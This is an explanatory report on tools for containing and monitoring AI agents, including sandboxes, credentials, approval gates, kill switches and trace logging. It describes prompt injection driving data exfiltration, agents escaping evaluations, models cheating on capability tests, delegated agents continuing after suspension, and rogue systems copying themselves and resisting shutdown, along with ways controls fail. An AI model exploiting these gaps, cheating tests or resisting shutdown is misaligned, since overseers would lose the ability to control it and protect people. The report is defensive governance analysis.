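# Research Investment to Contain and Monitor AI Agents, and Whether Governance Can Outpace the Technical Mechanisms

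## What are containment and monitoring, and who says the tools are missing?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as code, web browsers or payment services, with little human supervision. Containment means restricting what an agent can reach and change, using limits enforced outside the model. Monitoring means recording what an agent does and detecting harmful or unauthorised actions, during the run or after it. Both ideas are old in computer security, but they became pressing for AI once companies began connecting agents to live databases and customer accounts. Regulators and AI developers now broadly agree that agents need monitoring, but there is dispute about whether anyone has the tools to do it.

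### An agent at work in a bank

The model inside an agent is the same kind of large language model that powers a chatbot, and on its own it only produces text. Software called the harness connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The harness determines which actions the agent can take, an important point in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts the tools by what they do: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

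An example from Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, shows how the parts work together when a bank takes on a new client. An employee gives the agent a single instruction, to take on a company as a client and flag anything the compliance team should see. The model drafts a plan, which might be to verify the directors' identities, pull their credit histories, look for compliance risks, open a customer record and write to the client. It then requests a tool for the first step. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the job is done. No programmer fixed the sequence in advance. If the credit search finds two people with the same name, the agent may pick one without asking anybody.

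Most of the early steps only read data. The last few add an entry to the bank's database, perhaps set a credit limit, and send an email that nobody can unsend. The example is plausible, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the company's newest model for filling in online forms and updating customer records.

One of the client's documents might contain hidden instructions for the agent to send the file to an outside address, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Or, with no attacker involved, the agent might pull the wrong person's credit history and turn the client away because of it. The bank has four separate jobs in either case: confining the agent, recording its actions, detecting the harm, and stopping the agent or undoing what it did.

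Before the run, the bank confines the agent by giving it only the permissions that onboarding needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Engineers call this rule least privilege. If the agent has to run code, it does so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without access to other systems. An instruction not to email strangers does not count as containment, because the model may fail to follow it. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* makes the same distinction between a policy that an agent ought to follow and a control that prevents the action.

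A good control would block the stolen file but do little about the wrong credit history, since an agent barred from credit searches cannot onboard anyone. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a Eurasia Review op-ed on recent American security guidance, describes the general difficulty that an account can have permission to use a tool even when the task does not authorise every use of it.

Recording produces a trace, a record of the model calls, tool calls, data accessed and results in one agent run. A fuller trace also includes the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. A trace is more useful if it carries an agent identifier, a verifiable label that links each action to the agent and to whoever is responsible for it. Without one, the bank's database may show only that some authorised account opened a record. Even a bank willing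 to pay for complete traces would struggle to assemble them because, as Srikumar and Nguyen note, the data is held by several parties who do not share it.

Detection requires a person or program to read the trace and recognise the harm in it. A simple rule can catch an email to an unknown address. The mistaken credit search is much harder to spot because the log shows a permitted tool, a plausible name and a plausible decision, as it would for normal work. Catching it probably takes a second AI model or a reviewer who knows lending. Monitors also flag some harmless runs, and the share they flag, called the false positive rate, determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted.

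Interruption means pausing, slowing or shutting down a running agent. Rollback means undoing the effects of its actions, which is possible for a database entry but not for a sent email. Interruption is harder when an agent has passed part of its job to another. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator suspends the agent's authority and the screen confirms it, while a delegated agent goes on changing shipments through a separate service. The op-ed proposes a standard under which accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain out-of-scope actions within the time the mission requires. Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and ceased all activity.

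People can stop a run only if they detect that it has gone wrong, and detection depends on the trace. Confinement is the only one of these jobs that works without anyone watching, but someone has to have foreseen the failure. Srikumar and Nguyen respond in roughly this way to people who would rather sandbox agents than monitor them, arguing that constraints only work if someone can predict the failures, so monitoring is needed for the ones nobody predicted. That seems right as far as it goes, but an alert doesn't protect the client if it arrives after the client's file has left the bank.

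### Who says the tools are missing

Madhulika Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at the Partnership on AI, and Vinh Nguyen is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In July 2026 they wrote that the infrastructure for monitoring agents does not exist "in any mature form" for the volume and complexity of current deployments. They complain that regulators and safety experts assume banks and hospitals have equipment that those institutions lack.

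*AI Agent Governance*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges more broadly that both the study of agent governance and the development of interventions are in their infancy, with only a few researchers working on them. The guide is dated, since the agents it describes struggle with any task longer than an hour. Much more recently, Verma (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology responded to the agents that had broken out of evaluations that summer. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, she argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities, and that containment is impossible without detection.

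Governments have made a similar point more cautiously. In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a passage quoted by the company TinyFish, the agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until "security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature".

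*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that governance mechanisms for agents are only just beginning to emerge. The document, which has more than 100 contributors, including Srikumar, sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as least privilege, auditability and interruptibility. It finds that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity, with multi-agent systems and the supply chains behind agents among the least settled areas. Yet its executive summary also describes many recent AI incidents as preventable with existing methods, which is in tension with any unqualified claim that the tools are missing.

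Some people reject outright the claim that the tools are missing. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argued in August 2025 that many of the techniques people use to supervise other people will also work on agents, and that some will work better. The author's own experience with a coding agent slightly complicates that argument. The agent asked permission before running risky commands, but he often did not understand what it wanted to do. He eventually tired of the interruptions and gave it blanket permission for many common commands, which turned off part of the safeguard.

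### Three different claims

"The tools are missing" can mean at least three things:

- No tool exists that does the job.
- Tools exist, but they fail at scale or against capable agents.
- Tools exist and work well enough, but the people running agents do not adopt them.

Each claim needs different evidence. A single working product refutes the claim that no tool exists for a given job. That claim is plainly false for permission limits and basic activity logs inside one bank. It is more plausible for following a decision across several companies, where Srikumar and Nguyen are still calling for a shared format for traces.

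To find out whether a monitoring tool fails at scale, someone has to run it on thousands of onboardings and record the cost, the missed harms and the false positive rate. They then have to repeat the test with a stronger model inside the agent, because a good result against this year's agents may not hold for next year's. Someone can check for non-adoption by taking a past incident, identifying the available tool that would have stopped it, and finding out whether the operator was using it.

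Under this sorting, Srikumar and Nguyen mostly argue that tools fail at scale, though their wording is stronger. They point to the cost of keeping logs, the computing overhead of automated detection and the exhaustion of human reviewers, all problems with methods that already exist. Part of their case is about adoption. They say firms currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets, should decide based on the risk of each deployment, and could make this change on their own.

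The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If no tool exists, governments should fund research, because firms ordered to install one could only halt their agents or comply on paper. If tools exist but fail under load, the money should go to engineering that makes each monitored run cheaper and more reliable, and to standards such as a common trace format, which no single bank has much reason to write for the others. If good tools exist but operators don't use them, neither kind of spending would help much. Operators would need a legal duty to use the tools, or liability for the damage their agents cause.

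Mistaking neglect for a lack of tools, or the reverse, leads to bad policy. If firms are neglecting tools that already exist, funding more research gives them a respectable reason to wait. A law that requires firms to use a monitor with a terrible false positive rate will mostly produce alerts that people ignore.

These claims could all be true, but of different tools. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from September 2026, calls for investment in better control methods, in turning known techniques into usable tools, and in organisational changes so that companies adopt them. The essay says that known methods would have prevented that summer's best-known incident, but also that controlling agents is not a solved problem. Both can be true if more capable agents will need stronger controls. Casper and Mindermann also argue that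 better methods are not enough without stronger incentives to use them. Their remark about preventable incidents is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears, because it concerns AI incidents in general and their summary emphasises misuse such as cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery.

### How fast agents are gaining reach

Srikumar and Nguyen support their case for urgency by citing a rise in the share of "action" tools from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figures come from Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. He collected 177,436 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside services. The UK AI Security Institute puts the total a year earlier at around 5,000. A language model classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and human validators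 agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Stein then weighted the tools by monthly downloads, which he could match for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers.

The 65% is a share of downloads; action tools make up 36% of published tools. A download also does not show that an agent ever called the tool, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run in routine production. The direction of the trend is still informative. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. That is the worrying part for containment, because a browser has far fewer built-in limits than a tool built only to fetch credit files. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though Stein finds fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

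The usual measure of how long agents can work alone comes from METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates models by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks they can complete (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In 2023, GPT-4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 4 minutes. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). The agent's own running time can be quite different from the human time. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra on one test of computer use.

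The 16-hour estimate is very uncertain. METR cautions that measurements at that level are noisy, and Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for an earlier model with an estimate of 12 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated the model's cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using disallowed strategies. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

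*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also raises a serious objection to using such figures at all. Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that agents handle much shorter tasks in real jobs than the benchmark charts suggest. He also finds a growing gap between real-world results and forecasts, including extrapolations of METR's chart. In a survey Stein cites, 68% of agent deployers typically allowed their agents no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A person can read through ten steps, but a bank that gave an agent two working days' worth of onboarding would be relying on the trace and on whatever software reads it.

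## Which tools confine or stop an AI agent, and where do they fail?

Before anyone reads a trace, the bank can limit what its onboarding agent can do. An attempted action goes through several controls: the sandbox around the program, the rules on network connections, the credentials that open other systems, a check on the tool call, and sometimes a person's approval. Most of these come from ordinary computer security and do their narrow jobs well, but each checks something simple, such as a destination or a tool's name, and the harm often comes from something the control doesn't check.

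The companion report on agentic risk management that Casper, Mindermann and their co-authors published with the Singapore Consensus is the best guide to how mature these controls are. Three of its ten principles concern an agent's design: least privilege, traceable identity (establishing which agent acted and on whose authority) and auditability (being able to reconstruct what it did). Three concern testing and release: validated deployment (matching an agent's autonomy to what evaluations support), adversarial resilience (withstanding attack) and multi-agent stability (addressing failures that arise when agents interact). The other four apply while the agent runs: runtime assurance (checking that the agent still behaves as it did at approval), interruptibility, legibility (making its decisions understandable to people) and human oversight.

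Casper and Mindermann find the strongest agreement on the design principles, where developers have already adopted technical practices, and fewer established practices in testing and release. They mostly judge a control's maturity by whether several developers or public bodies have independently adopted or recommended it, and much of their evidence is the developers' own documentation. Such convergence is decent evidence that engineers know how to build a control, but much weaker evidence that the control will hold against a capable agent.

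### Why a written instruction is not a boundary

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "do not email anyone outside the bank". The language model receives that sentence as text, along with the employee's request and the client's documents, and generates its next step from all of it. Training makes the model likely to follow the operator's rule, but no step checks the proposed email against the rule and blocks it if it breaks the rule. A prompt injection adds text that conflicts with the rule, and the model may follow that text instead. On a long task, the model may also stop applying the rule or treat the case as an exception.

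A boundary is different because separate software enforces it. If the mail server refuses every address that is not on the bank's list, the email fails no matter what the model wrote. Engineers call such a limit deterministic because the same request always gets the same answer. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the AI company Anthropic argues that agent safety depends on deterministic limits on files, network and execution environment, and that permission prompts and safeguards inside the model are not enough on their own.

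Instructions are still worth writing because an agent that usually follows them runs into the boundary less often. They can also express rules that no mail filter can, such as "make sure this is the right person before you pull a credit history".

### Sandboxes and network restrictions

Suppose the bank's agent writes a script to extract the directors' names from a scanned company filing. Inside a sandbox, the script can reach a copy of the filing and little else, so a bad script can ruin only the copy. Network restrictions limit which servers anything in the sandbox can connect to, usually through a list of approved addresses.

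Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that limits on network access and file access are each weak without the other. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out secret keys stored on the machine if the network is open, or escape the sandbox and reach the network despite the network limit if files are unprotected.

This kind of isolation is among the most mature tools. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers arrived at it independently. OpenAI's coding agents built on GPT-5.3-Codex run with network access off by default and can edit only the files in their current workspace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a platform that manages many sandboxes and lets operators adjust how strict each one is. Google has proposed extending isolation to the hardware, so that an agent's data stays encrypted even while the processor works on it.

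The drawback of sandboxing is mostly upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, on the company's coding agent, describes it as safe but high-maintenance because every new capability needs configuring. Network limits probably reduce an agent's usefulness more. An agent that checks a company's directors needs access to public registries, a credit bureau and perhaps the news, and every address on the approved list gives it another way out. A short list is least practical for agents that browse the open web, and Stein's data showed that those general-purpose tools are driving the growth in agents' reach.

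Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several limits of sandboxes. A sandbox that allows outgoing connections can leak any data the agent can read, and one that lets the agent write to a project folder leaves the code there open to changes. Sandboxing also doesn't change what is sent to the model, so the client's files still reach the model's provider. A sandbox may also cover less than a buyer assumes. In one documented set-up, the agent's built-in file tools and its connections to outside services run outside the sandbox, directly on the user's machine.

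InfoQ reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along permitted network paths. The bank's agent could also leak data along a permitted path, because it has to email the client. The approved list must therefore include the mail service, which delivers to anyone. The network rule checks only that the connection goes to the mail service, not who receives the message or whose passport is attached. The bank needs a second rule inside the mail tool to check those.

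### Credentials and least privilege

The agent needs a credential to open a customer record or pull a credit history. This is typically a digital token that the database or credit bureau checks with each request. Under the principle of least privilege, the token should allow only what the agent needs to do its job. In older systems, an administrator sets an account's permissions once and rarely reviews them. Google argues that this is too loose for agents and that their permissions should change with the task and what the user currently wants. For example, the onboarding agent might have access to the credit files of one company's directors for one afternoon, and be allowed to write to the customer database only after the identity checks had passed.

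A short lifetime also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but software can still do a lot in that time. A program that sends one request a second can make 900 requests before a fifteen-minute token expires.

Casper and Mindermann call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. Fixed permissions are old and dependable. Permissions that change with the task are harder, because something has to translate "take on this company as a client" into a list of what the agent may read and write. Researchers have proposed software that turns plain-language permissions into access rules, which presumably shifts some of the risk to the translation step.

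Tight permissions make an agent less useful whenever a task takes an unexpected turn and the agent has to stop and ask. People respond by granting more than the task needs. Huawei's cloud business warned users of OpenClaw, a very popular open-source agent, "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". Without isolation, OpenClaw runs directly on the machine with its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also gains control of the machine. The developers of an open-source agent cannot prevent this because, as Casper and Mindermann point out, the people who deploy it decide in practice what it can do.

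Tighter permissions would do little to prevent the mistaken credit search. The bank could tie the permission to a date of birth, but the agent may well supply that date itself.

### Permission checks and human approval

The harness can inspect each tool call before running it. One rule might block attachments to any address outside the client's own domain, and another might cap the agent at twenty credit searches an hour. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends both checking access before execution and limiting the rate of calls. Such rules take little compute, and an attacker cannot override them with persuasive text. But someone has to write them, and they cover only what software can read from the call. For example, a rule can test whether a credit limit exceeds £50,000, but not whether the client can repay that much.

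An agent's harness can pause and ask a person to decide. Singapore's guidance to companies lists four occasions for doing so: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's approval step lets the reviewer change the details of an action before it goes ahead, which is more useful than only approving or rejecting it.

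Approval gates are easy to build, but it is hard to keep them meaningful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a developer can't start a large task and walk away when every file change and command needs approval. People also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are approving carelessly.

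In a test described by Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their block rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did no worse as sessions went on.

Anthropic says that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and testers with nothing at stake may click through prompts faster than people protecting their own files, but these factors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even so, the classifier shouldn't be treated as a boundary, because it let through 116 dangerous commands, about one in nine, and attackers can try to mislead it in ways that are impossible with a fixed rule. The catch rate also doesn't measure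 how many harmless commands the classifier holds up.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste in code more than concern about safety. Microsoft has also argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer, but it is hard to tell which actions those are. For example, the bank would send a large credit limit for approval, but probably not a credit search on the wrong director.

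Casper and Mindermann describe human oversight as still developing and find that approval of individual actions is already under strain. In research they cite, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. They also cite an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted their agents more often. This is mildly encouraging, provided someone is watching the agent and has a good way to interrupt it.

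### Agent identifiers

An organisation that receives a request from an agent can use the agent identifier to decide whether to trust it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that the receiving site can confirm that the agent sent them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, verifies these signatures. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, argues that agents should carry proof that they act on the user's behalf instead of presenting themselves as the user. The bank's log would then name both the onboarding agent and the employee who authorised it.

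Traceable identity is one of the better-developed principles. Casper and Mindermann see it shifting from something each application handles itself to a shared service offered by cloud platforms such as Google's and Alibaba's. Google's service ties an agent's credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. The remaining problems come from how long agents last. Software that coordinates agents can create, copy and destroy them quickly, which makes permanent credentials impractical. Other agents outlive the session of the person who authorised them, so organisations need a policy on whether the authority expires or passes to someone else.

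The user has little to do, but the bank has to issue and withdraw credentials, and outside services have to check them. An identifier blocks nothing by itself. It helps a service refuse or trace the agents that carry one, but anyone running a harmful agent has a strong reason to leave it off. A website that refused all unidentified traffic would turn away most of its human visitors.

### Harm made up of permitted actions

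Most of these controls examine one action or one connection at a time, but the harm can lie in the sequence. The onboarding agent is allowed to read the directors' passport scans for the identity checks, write a summary of the case, and email the client's accountant, whom the client has asked the bank to copy in. If the summary contains the passport numbers, the three permitted actions together cause a data breach. OpenAI argued in a submission to American standards officials, which Casper and Mindermann quote, that incidents might result from "the specific order and combination of tool calls" rather than from a failed login or a compromised machine.

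Nobody can list all the bad sequences of tool calls in advance. An agent with ten permitted tools can make ten calls in ten billion different sequences, not counting the names, amounts and addresses it might fill in.

A partial remedy is to make the rules depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, once the agent has opened a confidential file, the harness could block outgoing mail until a person has checked the draft. Security engineers call this information flow control, because the rule follows the data. Microsoft called for it after testing how agents interact at scale, and ByteDance has developed a method that treats an agent's run as a program that other software can analyse for security problems. The remedy would be hard for the bank to use, since the agent's job is to read confidential files and then write to people. A strict rule would stop that work, and every exception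 would allow some of the dangerous sequences again.

Dividing the work among several agents makes this harder. One agent reads the passports and passes a summary to a second, which sends the mail without ever having opened them. Unless the restriction stays attached to the data, neither agent's record shows a violation. Multi-agent stability is among the newest of the ten principles, and current measures are rather crude. Anthropic limits how many levels deep its agents can delegate and how many can run at once. Tencent gives each agent's sandbox its own operating-system kernel to keep a failure from spreading to others on the same machine. Such measures limit the damage from a failure, but someone still has to detect it.

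The companion report also leaves out agents that pursue a bad goal while working exactly as their engineers intended. Its controls are for compromised, misused, or malfunctioning agents, though Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the risk from agents with bad goals is broader.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Once something has gone wrong, the bank can stop inference, or running the model. This prevents the model from making new decisions, but it does not stop a queued payment or a script already running on a server, and delegated agents may also keep running.

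Revoking an agent's credentials blocks it from systems that check them, even if a copy of the agent is still running. Some services check only a token's expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. This is another reason to give tokens short lifetimes. Suspending the agent's account can also cut off staff and other software that depend on it. Restoring data from a backup repairs the records but does not stop the agent, so a bank that restores its database before cutting off the agent's access may have to restore it again.

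A kill switch is dependable only if it is out of the agent's reach. In a case study on OpenClaw, Singapore's regulator recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with. OpenAI and Huawei have published similar requirements for agents. Casper and Mindermann find broad agreement on this, with practice now moving from a plain off switch towards graduated responses. For example, IBM researchers propose a "containment ladder" that starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown.

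Graduated responses matter because stopping an agent partway through a task can leave work to clean up. If the bank stops the onboarding agent halfway through, it may be left with an open customer record and an unfinished identity check, and an employee has to find out which steps were complete. Operators who expect to lose a day's work to a false alarm will hesitate to use the switch. Google Cloud recommends "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that the operator can reverse each group as a unit.

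Rollback works best on effects that stay inside systems the operator controls. A changed file is easy to restore from a backup. A wrong entry in a bank's customer database is nearly as easy to fix if the bank can correct that entry alone, but restoring the whole database from last night's copy would also erase today's legitimate work. If data leaks, the bank can cancel an exposed password but can do nothing about an exposed passport scan.

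A step can also become irreversible over time. A mistaken credit limit is fully reversible until the client borrows against it. The bank has good reason to focus its reviewers' limited attention on steps it cannot undo. It can also make some of those steps reversible for a while, for instance by holding outgoing mail in a queue for ten minutes. Nobody would notice that delay in client onboarding, but it would be unworkable in share trading.

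Under the companion report's scheme, whoever controls the environment in which the agent acted is responsible for undoing the damage. That could be the bank, its cloud provider or both. Casper and Mindermann leave to future work the question of how to retire agents, including how to end their sub-agents and background tasks and preserve the evidence.

### Copies that no switch reaches

A developer can switch off a hosted model because the developer runs it. For each step the bank's agent takes, the harness sends a request to the provider's servers, and the provider can refuse it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and run a copy on their own hardware without contacting the developer. The developer can take the file off its website, but it cannot delete the copies or force an update on them, and users can remove the built-in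 safeguards fairly easily.

Casper and Mindermann describe the spread of risk as irreversible once a developer releases a model's weights. They report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that lag holds, most of what a hosted model can do will be available within about a year in open-weight models that no developer can switch off, which will limit any kill-switch law.

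An operator's own tools still work on an open-weight model. A bank that runs an open-weight agent on its own servers can sandbox it, revoke its credentials and shut it down. But the developer can't step in if the bank's controls fail, and if an operator is careless or malicious, there may be nobody else who can intervene. Hosted models have a milder version of this weakness, because when a provider cuts off access, the operator can often connect the same harness to a different model.

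The hardest case is an AI system that has copied itself onto machines without their owners' knowledge. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied such emergencies for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They consider standard defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential, but think these may be insufficient and that containing such an event would require advances in technical AI safety. Containment may also fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They found no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency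 response, so people with a working off switch could still lose hours arguing about whether to use it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents from deliberate resistance. An accident might involve many agents competing for a resource faster than people can follow. For such cases he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading, and thinks they could be introduced now with relatively little political difficulty. A system that actively works against its overseers would call for escalating measures, starting with isolating particular targets, then shutting down networks and, in the worst case, cutting the electricity supply.

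The later steps could themselves do terrible harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment, and he wants governments to prepare food, medicine and electricity supplies so that leaders would be less reluctant to order a shutdown. A shutdown also might not eliminate the system, which could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the network came back. Responders would therefore have to eliminate the threat before lifting any restrictions.

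Gruetzemacher sets detection aside and says the response should still work when detection is poor. This is hard to reconcile with the warning from Somani and colleagues about late discovery, because even an automatic circuit-breaker needs a trigger, which is a form of detection.

Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options that might remain if a dangerous system had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools sent after the rogue system. The first two would presumably also cripple hospitals and payment systems. In a crisis exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants acted as senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and a key need was to establish who was behind it. Agent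 identifiers would help only if the attacking agents carried them. This work consists of conceptual frameworks and simulated meetings, so it is better evidence of how unprepared governments are than of how a real system would behave.

The table's maturity ratings and division of responsibility draw mainly on Casper and Mindermann. They do not rate every tool separately, so some entries are inferences from the evidence above. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent, such as the bank.

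| Tool | Maturity | Main limit | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | High for a single agent | Leaves the files that the agent may edit open to damage | Whoever controls the product; the cloud platform supplies the environment |
| Network restrictions | High, but impractical for agents that need the open web | Data can leave through an approved connection | Deployer and cloud platform |
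| Least privilege and short-lived credentials | High for fixed permissions, still developing for permissions that follow the task | No protection against misuse of a valid permission | Agent developer and deployer |
| Checks before a tool call | High for fixed rules, early for AI classifiers | Usually cover one call at a time | Agent developer builds them; deployer sets the rules |
| Human approval | Widely available but under strain | Reviewers stop reading | Agent developer builds the interface; deployer chooses which actions need approval |
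| Agent identifiers | Fairly high on cloud platforms, unsettled for short-lived agents | No effect on agents that carry none | Model developer, agent developer, deployer and cloud platform |
| Limits on groups of agents | Low | Reduce the spread of a failure without finding its cause | Agent developer sets the limits; deployer tests the combination |
| Interruption | Agreed in principle, with graduated stops still developing | A developer's switch does not reach downloaded models or copies elsewhere | Agent developer builds it; deployer decides when to use it |
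| Rollback | High for backups, early for undoing whole agent runs | Cannot recall sent messages or leaked data | Whoever controls the environment in which the agent acted |

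## What does it take to monitor agents at scale?

To catch harm that builds up across permitted steps, the bank has to record each run, pick out the bad ones, have a person review them, and act on what the person finds. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, covers the automated part. It defines real-time failure detection as software that monitors an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or hands it to a person. The report, whose authors include Srikumar and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agents.

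Computing is only one of those costs. We can see the others by following a single trace from a run in which the agent takes on a small import company as a client.

### Logging the run

The harness can write a line to a log each time it calls the model or runs a tool. To reconstruct what happened, the bank would also need the text that went into the model, the text that came out, and the documents the agent opened. If an average trace takes up one megabyte, a million runs a day produce a terabyte of records. The bank can probably afford the disk space, but keeping the records searchable within seconds for years costs much more.

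Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to log every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports a Cisco survey of 2,050 IT staff, in which 57% said that collecting monitoring data had cost them more than the infrastructure they were monitoring. Cisco sells monitoring software, and the figure covers monitoring data in general, so it's only a rough guide to the cost of logging agent activity.

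Sampling can save money. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network security teams, facing a similar volume of data, began logging perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring common events but usually misses rare ones. If ten of the bank's million daily runs are harmful and it keeps one trace in a thousand, it will record a harmful run about once every hundred days. Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest varying the level of detail with the risk, which suits the bank better. It could keep a short record of every run and save the full text only for riskier steps, such as opening a customer account.

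Full traces also create a privacy problem, because they contain passport scans and credit histories. The log becomes a second copy of the bank's most sensitive data, and engineers without access to the original may be able to read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes deriving several limited views from one record. An engineer would see errors and timings, a compliance officer the evidence behind a decision, and the client what the agent did to its account. Each view would carry the same action identifier, so that later explanations stay linked to the original event.

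*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists cruder protections: redaction, limits on how long the bank keeps records, and summaries in place of full text. These can make detection harder. For example, a monitor can't spot a passport number in an outgoing email if the bank has deleted all passport numbers from the log. The bank could instead replace each number with a scrambled code that is always the same for that number, so software could recognise a match without revealing the number.

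Even if the bank logged everything it could, its record would be incomplete, because the model provider holds the reasoning text, the credit bureau knows what its own system returned, and the mail service knows whether the message arrived. The reasoning may be the hardest part to obtain. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, raise intellectual property and privacy concerns, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log them. The bank's own log may also have gaps. A newer report from Partnership on AI, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that companies need for monitoring.

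### What a common trace format would contain

The nearest thing to a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for the data software emits about its operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model, the conversation, the data source, the amount of text processed and any error. Message text is optional. This is a sensible default for privacy, but it means a basic trace records that the agent called the model but not what it asked.

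These conventions are still in development. They had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry.

Records built for debugging also tend to omit the facts that matter in a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* observes that a tool history may show that the agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it, or who can retract it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tries to fill this gap with eight fields for each action. One holds the approval, ideally with a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that action. Another holds the outcome that an outside system observed, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

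Combining these proposals with the privacy terms that Srikumar and Nguyen want in the format from the start gives roughly the following record:

| Part of the record | Entry for the bank's agent | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Identifier and version of each | Did the errors begin after an update? |
| Tool call | The credit search, with the name and birth date the agent supplied | Did it search for the right director? |
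| Data accessed | The credit file, with a digital fingerprint of the version it read | Whose data could have leaked? |
| Authority | The employee's request, the permission used and any approval | Did the task justify this action? |
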